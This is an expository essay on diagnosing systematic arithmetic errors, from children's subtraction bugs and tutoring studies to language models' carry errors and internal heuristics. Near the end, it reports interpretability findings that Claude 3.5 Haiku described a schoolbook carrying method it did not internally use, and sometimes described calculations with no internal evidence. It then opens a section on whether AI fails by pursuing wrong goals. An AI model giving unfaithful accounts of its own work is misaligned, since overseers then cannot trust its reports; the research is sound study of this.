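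Rule space also needs a list, usually of the skills, called attributes, that each problem requires. Researchers use it to work out what a student who lacks some of those skills should get wrong. In an example from Gierl and colleagues, 2½ + 4²⁄₄ = 7 requires adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers, and converting mixed numbers into improper fractions. With *k* independent skills there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible kinds of problem, or 1,023 for ten skills. Researchers reduce this number by deciding which skills depend on others. If the second and fourth of four skills each require the first, and the third requires the second, only 6 of the 15 combinations remain. As Gierl and colleagues emphasise, the results can be no better than these decisions. *Diagnosing Knowledge States in Algebra Using the Rule-Space Model* (Birenbaum, Kelly and Tatsuoka, 1993) applied the method to algebra.

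Later diagnostic models put the inconsistency into the probabilities. In a common version, called the DINA model, each problem has a slip rate *s*, the chance that a student with all the necessary skills gets it wrong, and a guess rate *g*, the chance that a student without them gets it right:

P(right) = 1 − *s* for a student who has the skills

P(right) = *g* for a student who lacks at least one of them

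The researchers estimate both rates by finding the values that make the whole group's answers most probable. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2 on four problems that need the same skill, and a student gets one of the four right. The probability of this result is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0036 for a student who has the skill and 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.41 for one who lacks it. The result is about 114 times more probable if the student lacks the skill, even though one answer is correct.

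But "slip" and "guess" are only names for answers that differ from the model's predictions. A student whose wrong rule happens to give the right answer counts as having guessed. If the estimated slip rate on a problem is very high, the researchers may have left out a skill that the problem requires, in which case the errors aren't careless.

### Correcting the error or reteaching the method

One reason to diagnose a student's wrong rule is to help a teacher correct it. In a series of studies published in 1989, Sleeman and colleagues tested whether this works better than teaching the procedure again. Human tutors gave some high-school algebra students "model-based remediation", identifying the student's error and explaining why it was wrong. They gave others "reteaching", explaining the correct method and ignoring the type of error. Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*,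 reports that both groups did better than students who got no help, and that the two kinds of help were equally effective. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that for skills taught mainly as rules, a conventional teaching program should work as well as one that diagnoses errors.

This result makes sense if students often switch rules, since a tutor may spend time refuting a rule the student was about to drop anyway. But it doesn't show that diagnosis is useless. Nicolson points out that the long explanations of errors left less time for teaching the correct method.

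Nicolson compared the two approaches with much shorter messages. SUMIT, an arithmetic practice program, could diagnose up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations. Its designers had compiled the list of bugs from errors that children made in an earlier version of the program. This mattered because the most common subtraction bug seems to occur only on the computer, so a list based on pencil-and-paper tests would not have included it. In 83 − 24, a child who should reduce the 8 to 7 instead takes 2 from 8 and enters 6.

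Nicolson divided a class of nine-year-olds into two groups matched on a written test, and each child had two 30-minute sessions. After an error, one version of SUMIT gave a hint based on its diagnosis, such as a reminder to add the 1 carried from the units. The other told the child to try again, and explained the correct method only if the child asked for help or made three errors on a problem.

On a second written test, the group with diagnosis had improved by 0.75 standard deviations and the other group by 0.30, but this difference was not statistically significant. The number of bugs fell significantly more in the group with diagnosis. However, Nicolson counted nearly every error as a bug, except for wrong number facts, so the result shows fewer procedural errors but not necessarily fewer settled wrong rules. The result also depended on a few children who began with low scores, one of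 whom went from 5 to 30 out of 30.

The two versions differed in more than diagnosis, although Nicolson says that was the only difference. The hints also gave children the next step after their first error, while the other group might have to wait until their third. A fairer comparison would have given the other group an equally short and immediate reminder of the correct step, without any diagnosis.

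Nicolson suggests that the weaker children gained most because they needed a different kind of help. A child who understands the procedure can usually find a slip after a warning, but one whose grasp of it is shaky may respond by inventing a "patch", as in repair theory, and a faulty patch could be hard to get rid of later. The study didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, it's a good reason to find out whether an error is a slip before telling a child to try again.

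## Finding a wrong rule that nobody has listed

Diagnostic programs such as SUMIT and DEBUGGY can recognise only the bugs on their lists. Researchers have tried to find unlisted rules by reading the tests themselves, predicting bugs from a theory, and having a computer work out a rule from a child's answers.

### Reading the tests that DEBUGGY could not explain

Analysts first used DEBUGGY to remove the tests that its list of known bugs already explained, then studied the rest by hand. According to VanLehn, whenever they saw even a hint of a new bug, they wrote it as a precise procedure and added it to the list. DEBUGGY could then find the same bug in other children's tests, even when a second bug partly hid it.

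By 1980 few new bugs were appearing, and Brown and VanLehn thought their catalogue was converging. It contained 103 bugs at the end of the Southbay study. VanLehn and two other analysts had examined the tests thoroughly and were confident that few undiscovered bugs remained in them. But discoveries can also slow because the remaining bugs are hard for people to notice, and VanLehn's next computer model showed that this was partly true.

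### Predicting bugs before anyone sees them

Researchers can use a theory of how bugs arise to predict wrong answers they have not yet seen a child give. The first version of repair theory generated 33 subtraction procedures. One was correct, one was a star bug, and 21 were known bugs. Nobody had seen a child use the other ten. When Brown and VanLehn first tested the theory in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs, so analysts found several of the predicted bugs in the three months before the final count. These discoveries are good evidence for the theory, although it still did not generate most of the known bugs.

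VanLehn's next model, Sierra, learned subtraction by working through three sequences of lessons based on textbooks. The partial procedures it formed along the way represented what a child might know at different points in the course. VanLehn gave 30 of these partial procedures a subtraction test. Whenever one got stuck, Sierra tried every repair and completed a separate copy of the test for each repair that worked.

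One partial procedure, for example, could not borrow from zero. It first got stuck on the fourteenth problem, 102 − 39, and produced 20 completed tests. In each test, Sierra used the same repair every time it reached the same impasse. The test had seven columns that required borrowing from zero, so choosing a repair separately for each column would have produced about 20⁷ tests, which is more than a billion. Sierra's results therefore predict consistent bugs, not the answers of children who switch between repairs.

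VanLehn gave all 893 of Sierra's tests to DEBUGGY, as if children had written them. It could match only 1% of them, because most of the procedures weren't on its list. VanLehn added 44 bugs to the list, including some star bugs, and ran DEBUGGY again on the tests of the 1,147 real students. Six of the new bugs turned up in the students' tests, which VanLehn called "quite a surprise".

The six bugs occurred 20 times in all. Two occurred seven times each, one three times, and three once each. The longer list allowed 10,878 single bugs and pairs, about twice as many as before. That doubles the earlier estimate of the chance of a lucky match on eight errors, to about 1 in 9,200. A chance that small can't explain seven occurrences of the same bug. The three bugs that occurred once are less certain, since DEBUGGY also accepted matches that were not exact.

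### How much of the children's behaviour did Sierra predict?

Sierra generated about a third of the bugs that DEBUGGY found in children. Many children had several bugs at once, so VanLehn also compared complete sets of bugs. The children had 134 different sets and Sierra produced 119, but only 11 appeared in both.

This result understates how well Sierra did. A model that can generate a third of the bugs can generate only about a ninth of the possible pairs, because it needs both bugs in each pair. The 11 shared sets also included five of the eleven most common sets, and 73 of the 375 students with bugs had one of those five. VanLehn found that many of the other students had one of Sierra's bugs and also made an error in columns with a zero on top. If Sierra had been able to add such errors to its other bugs, the number of shared sets would have risen from 11 to 43.

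The most common diagnosis, Smaller-From-Larger by itself, was not among the shared sets. Sierra generated this bug only in combination with a star bug, Only-Do-First&Last-Columns. VanLehn traced the problem to Sierra's language for representing procedures, which could not express "do this for every column". Of the 108 predicted sets that no student had, 53 contained a star bug.

VanLehn warned against judging a theory by such figures alone and used them mainly to compare theories on the same data. By this count, Young and O'Shea's model generated 10 of the observed bugs and repair theory generated 12, down from the original 21 because VanLehn no longer counted some variants as separate bugs. The comparison may be unfair to Young and O'Shea's model, which they built when researchers knew of fewer bugs.

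### Why a theory should not predict everything

It would be easy to improve these totals without explaining anything. A program that generated every possible subtraction procedure would predict all the bugs children have, including those nobody has found yet, but it would fit any other set of bugs equally well.

Brown and VanLehn therefore also judged a theory by what it did not generate. They relied on experts to identify star bugs, such as always borrowing from the tens column, and counted only those against a theory that generated them. They couldn't count every unobserved procedure as a mistake, because their catalogue was incomplete and a rare bug might be the most informative one.

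This makes the experts' judgement part of the test, and the six bugs that Sierra found are a reason to be cautious about that judgement. One of them, Only-Do-Units, occurred in a single student. It resembles repair theory's star bug, in which an imaginary child subtracts only the units column but borrows perfectly. The real student may not have been able to borrow at all, or the diagnosis may have fit the student's answers by chance. Still, experienced analysts had been wrong to say that few bugs remained in a set of tests, and saying that no child will ever do something is a stronger claim.

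VanLehn argued that a theory also explains little if its author can adjust it to produce each new bug. For example, some children write the bottom digit whenever the top digit is zero, so that 0 − 7 becomes 7. Young and O'Shea produced this error by adding a rule for it to their model. They suggested that children remember from addition that zero plus a number is that number. VanLehn found this plausible but pointed out that it doesn't explain why children would carry over only addition's rules about zero.

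Brown and VanLehn tried to make it hard to adjust their theory to fit individual bugs. In repair theory, any repair can apply to any impasse, so anyone who adds a repair to explain one bug must also accept the procedures it generates at other impasses. Some of those procedures may be real bugs that nobody has found, but others may be star bugs. A child with the 0 − 7 = 7 bug still borrows correctly in other columns, so generating it would have required a repair powerful enough to invent the whole borrowing procedure. Brown and VanLehn refused to add such a repair because it could have produced almost anything.

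This strictness left the bug unexplained, although it occurred in 43 students, and Sierra could not generate it either. But when a strict theory predicts a bug that is later found, the success is stronger evidence for the theory, because its author could not easily have made it predict something else.

### Working backwards from the answers

A teacher who wants to understand one child can use a computer to search for a procedure that would produce that child's answers. This doesn't require a theory that predicts every child's bugs.

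Langley and colleagues built a program for this, called ACM. It had a list of seven actions but no list of bugs. The actions included adding ten to a digit, reducing a digit by one, finding the difference between two digits, and moving to the next column. ACM searched for sequences of these actions that would give the child's answer. It then compared the actions in those sequences with others the child could have taken, to work out when the child used each one.

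Suppose a child writes 885 − 297 = 612 instead of 588. ACM finds one short sequence of steps that gives this answer, in which the child takes 5 from 7, 8 from 9 and 2 from 8. Taking the bottom digit from the top one would explain only the last step, but taking the smaller digit from the larger explains all three. This second rule, called Smaller-From-Larger, also predicts the child's answer of 41 for 83 − 44, and ACM has found it without having it on a list.

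Langley and colleagues estimated that an unrestricted ACM search for a seven-step solution would take more than eleven days. They cut this to about a minute by ruling out steps that seemed psychologically implausible, such as reducing the same digit twice in a row. ACM also ignored sequences much longer than the correct solution, because wrong procedures are usually shorter. But these restrictions excluded at least one real bug, in which a child reduces a digit in the bottom row. ACM could discover new combinations of its actions, but it could not discover actions, or uses of them, that its designers had ruled out.

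Langley and colleagues tested ACM on the eleven most common subtraction bugs, using 20 problems with the answers each bug would produce. ACM found a plausible procedure for each bug. In another test, it detected a change from correct answers on the first ten problems to Smaller-From-Larger answers on the last ten. However, none of these answers contained slips, and Langley and colleagues had not yet tried ACM on subtraction done by real children.

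### Building a program that fits the answers

Program synthesis methods automatically write a program to fit a set of examples. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) applied program synthesis to children's arithmetic. Its system combines simple operations into longer procedures, which can include repeated steps and choices between two methods.

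One of their examples is a student who gives these answers:

- 46 + 3 = 13
- 16 + 8 = 15
- 85 + 6 = 19
- 42 + 56 = 98
- 18 + 30 = 48

The first three are wrong and the last two are right. The system begins by listing ways to get each digit. The table shows three ways to get the 8 at the end of 98, and what each would give on two other problems.

| Possible rule for the units digit | 42 + 56 | 18 + 30 | 23 + 14 |
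|---|---|---|---|
| Add the digits in the units column | 2 + 6 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Multiply the two digits of the top number | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Add the top tens digit and bottom units digit, then subtract the top units digit | 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 | 1 + 0 − 8 = −7 | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 |

The student's answer of 48 rules out the third possibility but not the second, which also gives 8. An answer to 23 + 14 would rule out the second. The system looks for explanations that fit every problem and combines them where it can. For instance, if the student adds the digits in both the units and tens columns, the system can describe this as one action repeated in each column.

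In the first three problems, adding all the digits explains each answer, since 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, 1 + 6 + 8 = 15 and 8 + 5 + 6 = 19. No single method covers all five problems, so the system looks for a difference between the two groups. It finds that the second number has no tens digit in the first group. The resulting program has two parts:

1. If the second number has only one digit, add all three digits.
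2. Otherwise, add each column separately.

This program predicts 14 for 27 + 5, instead of 32. The simulated student in the BUGGY game would also have answered 14, but it added up all the digits of larger numbers too. On 42 + 56, it would have written 17 instead of 98.

The five problems don't show what the student would do with three-digit numbers. The student may have learned to repeat the same step in every column, or a method for exactly two columns. As Feldman and colleagues point out, only more answers from the student could show which.

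### When the search finds too much

Feldman and colleagues first tried their system on 40 error patterns from a book for teachers, and it reproduced 28. The other 12 included word problems, procedures with too many steps, and errors that required an operation unlike anything in the correct method. The researchers could have added the strange operation by hand for one of these, but they chose not to count that as a success.

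They then took answers from 296 students, divided each student's work into sets of three or four similar problems, and kept the 868 sets that contained an error. They read these and judged that 111 showed a clear wrong rule. The system produced a program for 95 of the 111, and in 59 cases the program exactly matched a rule that the researchers thought the student might be following.

The 86% result is weak evidence that the system had found the rules the students were using. The programs only had to reproduce the three or four answers the system had built them from, and a search through many rules can easily match so few answers by chance.

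One of the system's programs matched a student's answers but probably not the student's rule. The student wrote 20 + 70 = 50, 44 + 32 = 12 and 57 + 10 = 47, apparently subtracting the smaller number from the larger instead of adding. The program subtracted when the top digit was larger and otherwise wrote a 5, which was there only to fit the first answer. On 30 + 90, subtracting would give 60, but the program would put another 5 in the tens place.

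When several programs fitted all the answers, the system chose one arbitrarily. Feldman and colleagues suggest that it should prefer more plausible programs. This would require knowing something about what students are likely to do, much as Brown and VanLehn needed star bugs to keep their theory from generating too many bugs.

The system also did worse on sets that included correct answers. Its program was accurate for 36% of these, compared with 57% of the sets where every answer was wrong. This is a serious limitation, because many important bugs, including Borrow-Across-Zero, give correct answers on some problems. The researchers had already selected sets that seemed to show a rule, so the system didn't have to decide whether a student was following one. They left separating systematic errors from random ones to future work.

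### Estimating how often a student uses a rule

A different method, Bayesian inverse planning, uses a short list of wrong rules but doesn't assume that a student always follows them. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2016) used it in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* to study how people solve equations. The method starts with a model of how someone with a certain understanding of algebra would choose each step. It then works backwards from the steps a person took to the understanding that probably produced them.

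The probability that the person takes step *a* when looking at equation *s* is

P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* measures how useful the step would seem for solving the equation quickly, given the person's understanding. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses useful steps. If β is 0, all the available steps are equally likely. If it is 2, a step whose *Q* is higher by 1 is about seven times as likely. The model then uses Bayes' rule to compare different levels of understanding:

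P(understanding | steps) ∝ P(steps | understanding) × P(understanding)

Four of the model's six measures of understanding correspond to particular wrong rules, such as combining unlike terms (turning 1 + 3*x* into 4*x*) or multiplying only the first term in a bracket (turning 3(2 + 5*x*) into 6 + 5*x*). The other two are the accuracy of the person's arithmetic and β.

The separate measure for arithmetic helps to distinguish wrong rules from slips. Suppose someone goes from *x* + 5 = 12 to *x* = 17. They may have moved the 5 without changing its sign, or tried to work out 12 − 5 and got it wrong. If their other arithmetic is accurate, the first explanation becomes more likely. The model gives a range of probable values for each measure, so its results can also show when there is too little evidence to be sure.

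This method can't discover a new wrong rule. Someone who follows an unlisted rule will seem to be bad at arithmetic or planning, or to be using one of the four listed rules. This limitation may be acceptable where a few rules cause most errors. Rafferty and colleagues later applied inverse planning to fractions in *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*, which cites earlier research in which a limited number of wrong rules accounted for many errors.

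In the 2016 study, the researchers used the model's estimates to choose lessons for adults recruited online. Some of the 164 people in the final analysis received a lesson on their weakest skill, and the rest received a lesson chosen at random. Both groups improved, with no reliable difference between them. However, people improved more after a lesson on a skill they were far from mastering than after one on a skill they had already mastered. So the estimates seem to contain useful information, but as in the earlier studies of tutoring, choosing help by diagnosis did not clearly work better.

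### Predicting the next mistake from one example

Language models can also try to infer a student's rule without a list. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) provides a large test of this ability. Its library contains 101 wrong rules from 67 sources in research on learning and mathematics education. Each rule is a small program that can produce a student's wrong answer and the working behind it. The library also has 498 problem templates, which can generate more than a million different problems.

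In the main test, a language model is given one problem with a student's wrong answer and has to predict the same student's answer to another problem. For example, a student works out √(*x*² + 25) for *x* = 8 and gets 13. The student has apparently added 8 and 5, as if the square root of a sum were the sum of the square roots. The next problem is to find how far someone is from the start after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The correct answer is √73, or about 8.5, but the model should predict 11.

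Chen and colleagues tested nine models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. When asked for the right answer, the models solved 65.7% of the problems on average. The table shows how often they predicted the student's wrong answer.

| What the model saw | Next problem from the same template | Next problem from a different template |
|---|---|---|
| The student's wrong answer | 56.1% | 40.5% |
| The wrong answer and the student's working | 64.6% | 46.5% |

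Changing the problem's template therefore lowered the average by 15.6 percentage points without the student's working and by 18.1 points with it. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, did best. Given only the answer, it was right 77.1% of the time on the same template and 56.9% on a different one. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The drop from changing the template is more informative, because it occurred in every model in the study.

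Chen and colleagues conclude that models often match features of a template instead of learning the student's procedure. This is probably part of the explanation, but one wrong answer can also fit several procedures. In one of the library's examples, a student adds ten to a column but never reduces the digit to its left. The student writes 408 − 384 = 124 instead of 24, and 561 − 526 = 45 instead of 35. A student who forgets the reduction only when borrowing from the hundreds would also write 124 but would get the second problem right. A model that saw the first problem and predicted 35 for the second would be wrong according to the library, even though 35 is consistent with what it saw. Such rules are less likely to give different answers on problems from the same template, so some of the drop may come from the ambiguity of a single example.

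When Chen and colleagues described the wrong rule in words and asked the models to apply it, the models did even worse, giving the expected wrong answer only 32.3% of the time. Ambiguous examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because words such as "distribute" and "cancel" leave it unclear exactly where the student goes wrong, and because developers train models to correct mistakes rather than imitate them.

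The simulated students in MalruleLib are also more consistent than real ones. Few bugs in children's subtraction lasted even from one test to the next. A model that scored 100% on this benchmark could therefore still fail to predict the next answer of a child who keeps changing repairs. Chen and colleagues call misconceptions "remarkably stable", but the finding they cite, that children's understanding of fractions predicts their achievement in mathematics years later, doesn't show that a child keeps using the same wrong rule.

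## Wrong rules in the arithmetic of language models

Language models also make arithmetic errors, and researchers can study these more closely than a child's because they can give a model thousands of problems and can read and change the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Most of the errors below come from small or old models, and nearly all from models working without a calculator. They are useful for illustrating diagnosis, but they don't show the limits of current AI. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) introduce *Close enough?*, their study of multiplication errors, by noting that AI has already produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

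### An unnecessary question

Gopher's unnecessary question, "What's 6?", is an early example from 2022. The sample dialogues in its prompt all had two unknowns, but the instructions above them described a computer system that evaluates expressions "involving zero or more unknown variables". Shah and colleagues tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. The table shows how many questions different rules would produce.

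| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown, then answer (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but always ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three rules fit the sample dialogues, but only the last fits what Gopher usually did in the test. This rule has two versions. Gopher may have treated the 6 as the name of an unknown, or it may have asked a question only because every sample dialogue started with one. In the published dialogue the user replied "6", so both versions lead to the answer 8. A reply of "5" could have distinguished them, because a model that treated 6 as an unknown would answer 5 + 2 = 7.

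In the published dialogues, Gopher also answered −4 instead of 2 for 6 + *u* with *u* = −4. It correctly answered −3 for −1 + *g* with *g* = −2, so it wasn't following a rule of repeating the user's number. The −4 therefore looks like a slip, whereas Gopher asked the unnecessary question for other expressions too, such as 9 − 8 and −5 + 2.

### Looking one digit ahead

People usually add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit before the digits to its right, even though a carry from those columns can change it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models handle this by considering only one column to the right.

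Suppose a model following this rule adds two three-digit numbers. The hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the units, which the rule does not use, so the model's choice is random.

The rule succeeds on 147 + 293 = 440. The tens digits add up to 13, which produces a carry whatever happens in the units, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. But it can fail on 147 + 255 = 402:

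1. The tens digits add up to 4 + 5 = 9, so the rule adds a carry half the time.
2. Without the carry, the first digit is 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4.
3. For the tens digit, the rule looks at the units, where 7 + 5 = 12. It correctly adds a carry and writes 0.
4. The units digit is 2, so the whole answer is 302.

A child who never carries would write 392, so the exact wrong answer could distinguish the two rules. Baeumel and colleagues report how often the digits were right, but not which wrong digits appeared. Their test is therefore weaker than a DEBUGGY diagnosis, which depended on matching a child's wrong answers.

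They tested two models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on five kinds of problems, with 100 of each. The table shows how often the first digit was right.

| Kind of problem | Example | The rule predicts | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens produce a carry directly | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
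| Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, with no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

Nearly all the errors are where the rule predicts them, which is good evidence that distant carries cause the difficulty. But the models were more accurate than the rule predicts. A model that ignored the units would treat the last two kinds of problem alike. If it added a carry 70% of the time, it would get about 70% of one kind right and 30% of the other. Whatever the share, the two accuracies should add up to about 100%, but Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%. Unless the two sets of problems differed in some other way, both models made some use of the units.

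Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of ordinary sums, and Gemma scored 97.1% when the prompt contained no worked example. But their calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the rule would be right 95% of the time. That is closer to Mistral's 94.6% but further from Gemma's score.

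Llama-3-8B, a third model, usually writes three digits as a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and produces. It got the first digit right on all the hard three-digit problems. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it six-digit sums, which it had to answer in two tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds. This model still had the weakness, but three-digit problems could not reveal it.

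The researchers also looked for the missing information inside the models by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's internal state. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the first digit, the probes identified the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time. They did notably better on the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the units at this stage. But computing the first digit doesn't require the answer's units digit, only whether the units produce a carry, so a probe for that carry would have been a better check.

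### A coin toss or a noisy carry?

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest a different explanation, based on how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the exact quantity is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1. But the model's estimate contains random noise:

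carry used = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

Here Φ is the exact quantity, ε is the noise, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the noise turns 1.02 into 0.98, the model loses the carry. In Qwen3-4B, errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05.

Both explanations predict errors when the tens digits add up to 9, but they differ on which of those problems are hardest. The one-digit rule gets the first digit wrong half the time on both 140 + 250 = 390 and 254 + 145 = 399. In the noise account, Φ is 0.90 for the first problem and 0.99 for the second, so with noise of 0.05, the model would make an error about 2% of the time on the first and 42% on the second.

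Averaged over all possible units digits, the same noise predicts 68% accuracy when the units produce a carry and 76% when they don't. Mistral and Gemma scored between 71% and 86% on these problems. The comparison is rough because the noise estimate comes from a different model and longer sums, but the scores are much closer to these predictions than to the 50% that the one-digit rule predicts. Sorting the hard problems by the total of their units digits would test the two explanations directly.

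Wen and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's internal state would change its answer. When they shifted the state in the direction that separates a larger carry from a smaller one, the output digit switched. Answers near a boundary switched after a smaller shift than answers far from one. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, since a probe may find information that the model never uses.

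Wen and colleagues then used two probes to correct the model, one for the current column's total and one for the carry. This raised its accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. They take this to mean that the model keeps the correct information even when its output is wrong. That seems true of some errors, but this version of the method corrected only about 30% of the wrong digits. Supplying the true carry in another test raised that share to 69%, which supports their view that the carry is the main source of the errors.

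### Random errors in predictable places

Larger models make similar errors when they have to write down a long sum without working or tools. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. They found two common kinds of error:

- In a close carry error, the model adds a carry when the column to the right totals 9, or leaves one out when it totals 10.
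- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.

Together, these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it matched at least the first six digits of a shifted sum. They allowed shifts of up to ten places either way, but a random answer would match one of the shifted sums only about once in 50,000 tries.

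The misalignments may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokens hold up to three digits each, and it was more accurate when the numbers had a multiple of three digits.

The close carry errors behaved more like slips. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of failing at each close carry, regardless of what happened at the others. It will then get a sum with *n* close carries right with probability

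(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 15 close carries independently has a 2% chance of failure, the chance of getting them all right is about 74%. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first error. The results were often near this prediction, though several models did better than expected at the last close carry. So we can predict where these errors may occur and that the digit will be wrong by one, but not which close carry will fail. A pattern in where errors occur therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is following a wrong rule. Independence between columns also doesn't show whether the same column would fail again if someone repeated the sum.

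The noise explanation may apply only to addition. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication errors, it did worse than assuming a constant error rate. They found that 92.7% of the model's 3,542 wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). If the model had chosen wrong digits at random, we would expect 44%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

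This is far from random, but it leaves four possible wrong digits, so it isn't a bug in the sense used for children. It also doesn't describe language models in general. The figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a smaller model that got more answers right, and no better than chance for the Llama and Gemma models in the study. A tester would have to diagnose each model separately, and probably each operation.

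### Is a mixture of small rules one rule?

A short rule can describe a model's errors even if nothing inside the model resembles that rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama-3-8B, solve short problems such as 226 − 68 = 158. They found that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a step-by-step procedure. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers and slightly raised the scores of matching answers. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others to an even first number. The model answers correctly when these small increases together give the correct answer the highest score.

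In Llama-3-8B, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a pattern of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. A child who is missing a step in subtraction will have trouble with every problem that requires it. In a mixture of patterns, the others can often make up for a missing one, so the same fault may cause an error on one problem but not on a very similar one.

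Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. This helps explain why the model fails but doesn't predict which wrong answer it will give.

A useful rule has to be much shorter than a list of the answers and has to predict new ones. Such a mixture does not meet this standard just because the whole network is a fixed procedure that produces the answers, and neither does the rule "subtract correctly, except that 305 − 117 is 98". A mixture can meet it if its parts fail in a regular way. On Llama-3-8B's short problems, the evidence points to many small patterns, while on six-digit sums the one-digit rule predicts which digit is likely to be wrong. These findings are compatible, because the small patterns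 describe the mechanism and the one-digit rule describes the behaviour. But someone trying to repair the model might find no place where it stores the one-digit rule.

### The model's explanation of its own method

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a simpler mixture of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. For 36 + 59, one route through the model estimated the sum as near 92. A second route used the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

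When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The internal evidence showed the same two routes as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do arithmetic without being shown a method for doing it internally.

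A child's explanation can also be wrong, but Sleeman's most convincing algebra diagnosis came from a student who described the faulty step. A tester who trusted Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation would have looked for errors in carrying, a step the model did not seem to perform. Having a model write its working before the answer might help, because the answer can then depend on the working, but this isn't guaranteed. Anthropic reports that when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation for which there was no internal evidence.

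The internal evidence also has weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they traced the steps in a more readable but imperfect copy of the model. They therefore tested some of their conclusions by changing features inside the original model. In one test, the model was completing the year in a journal citation, which required the same kind of addition. They replaced the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9. The model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as they expected.

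Wrong answers could provide another check. If the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a bad estimate should make the answer wrong by exactly ten. The problem 32 + 57 = 89 would test this better than 36 + 59, where forgetting to carry also gives an answer that is ten too low, 85. Because 32 + 57 needs no carry, forgetting to carry could not explain an answer of 79 or 99.

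## Asking a language model the same question many times

A tester who gave a child the same subtraction problem twenty times would learn little, because the child would remember the earlier answers. A language model can start each conversation without any memory of earlier ones, and it usually picks its words partly at random, so researchers can ask it one question many times and see how much the answers vary. In 2026 two groups used this method to study how consistent models are and reached quite different conclusions.

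### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its separate answers scatter around that average:

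Error = Bias² + Variance

Statisticians usually apply this formula to many versions of a model, each with different training. Hägele and colleagues applied it to repeated answers from one finished model. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

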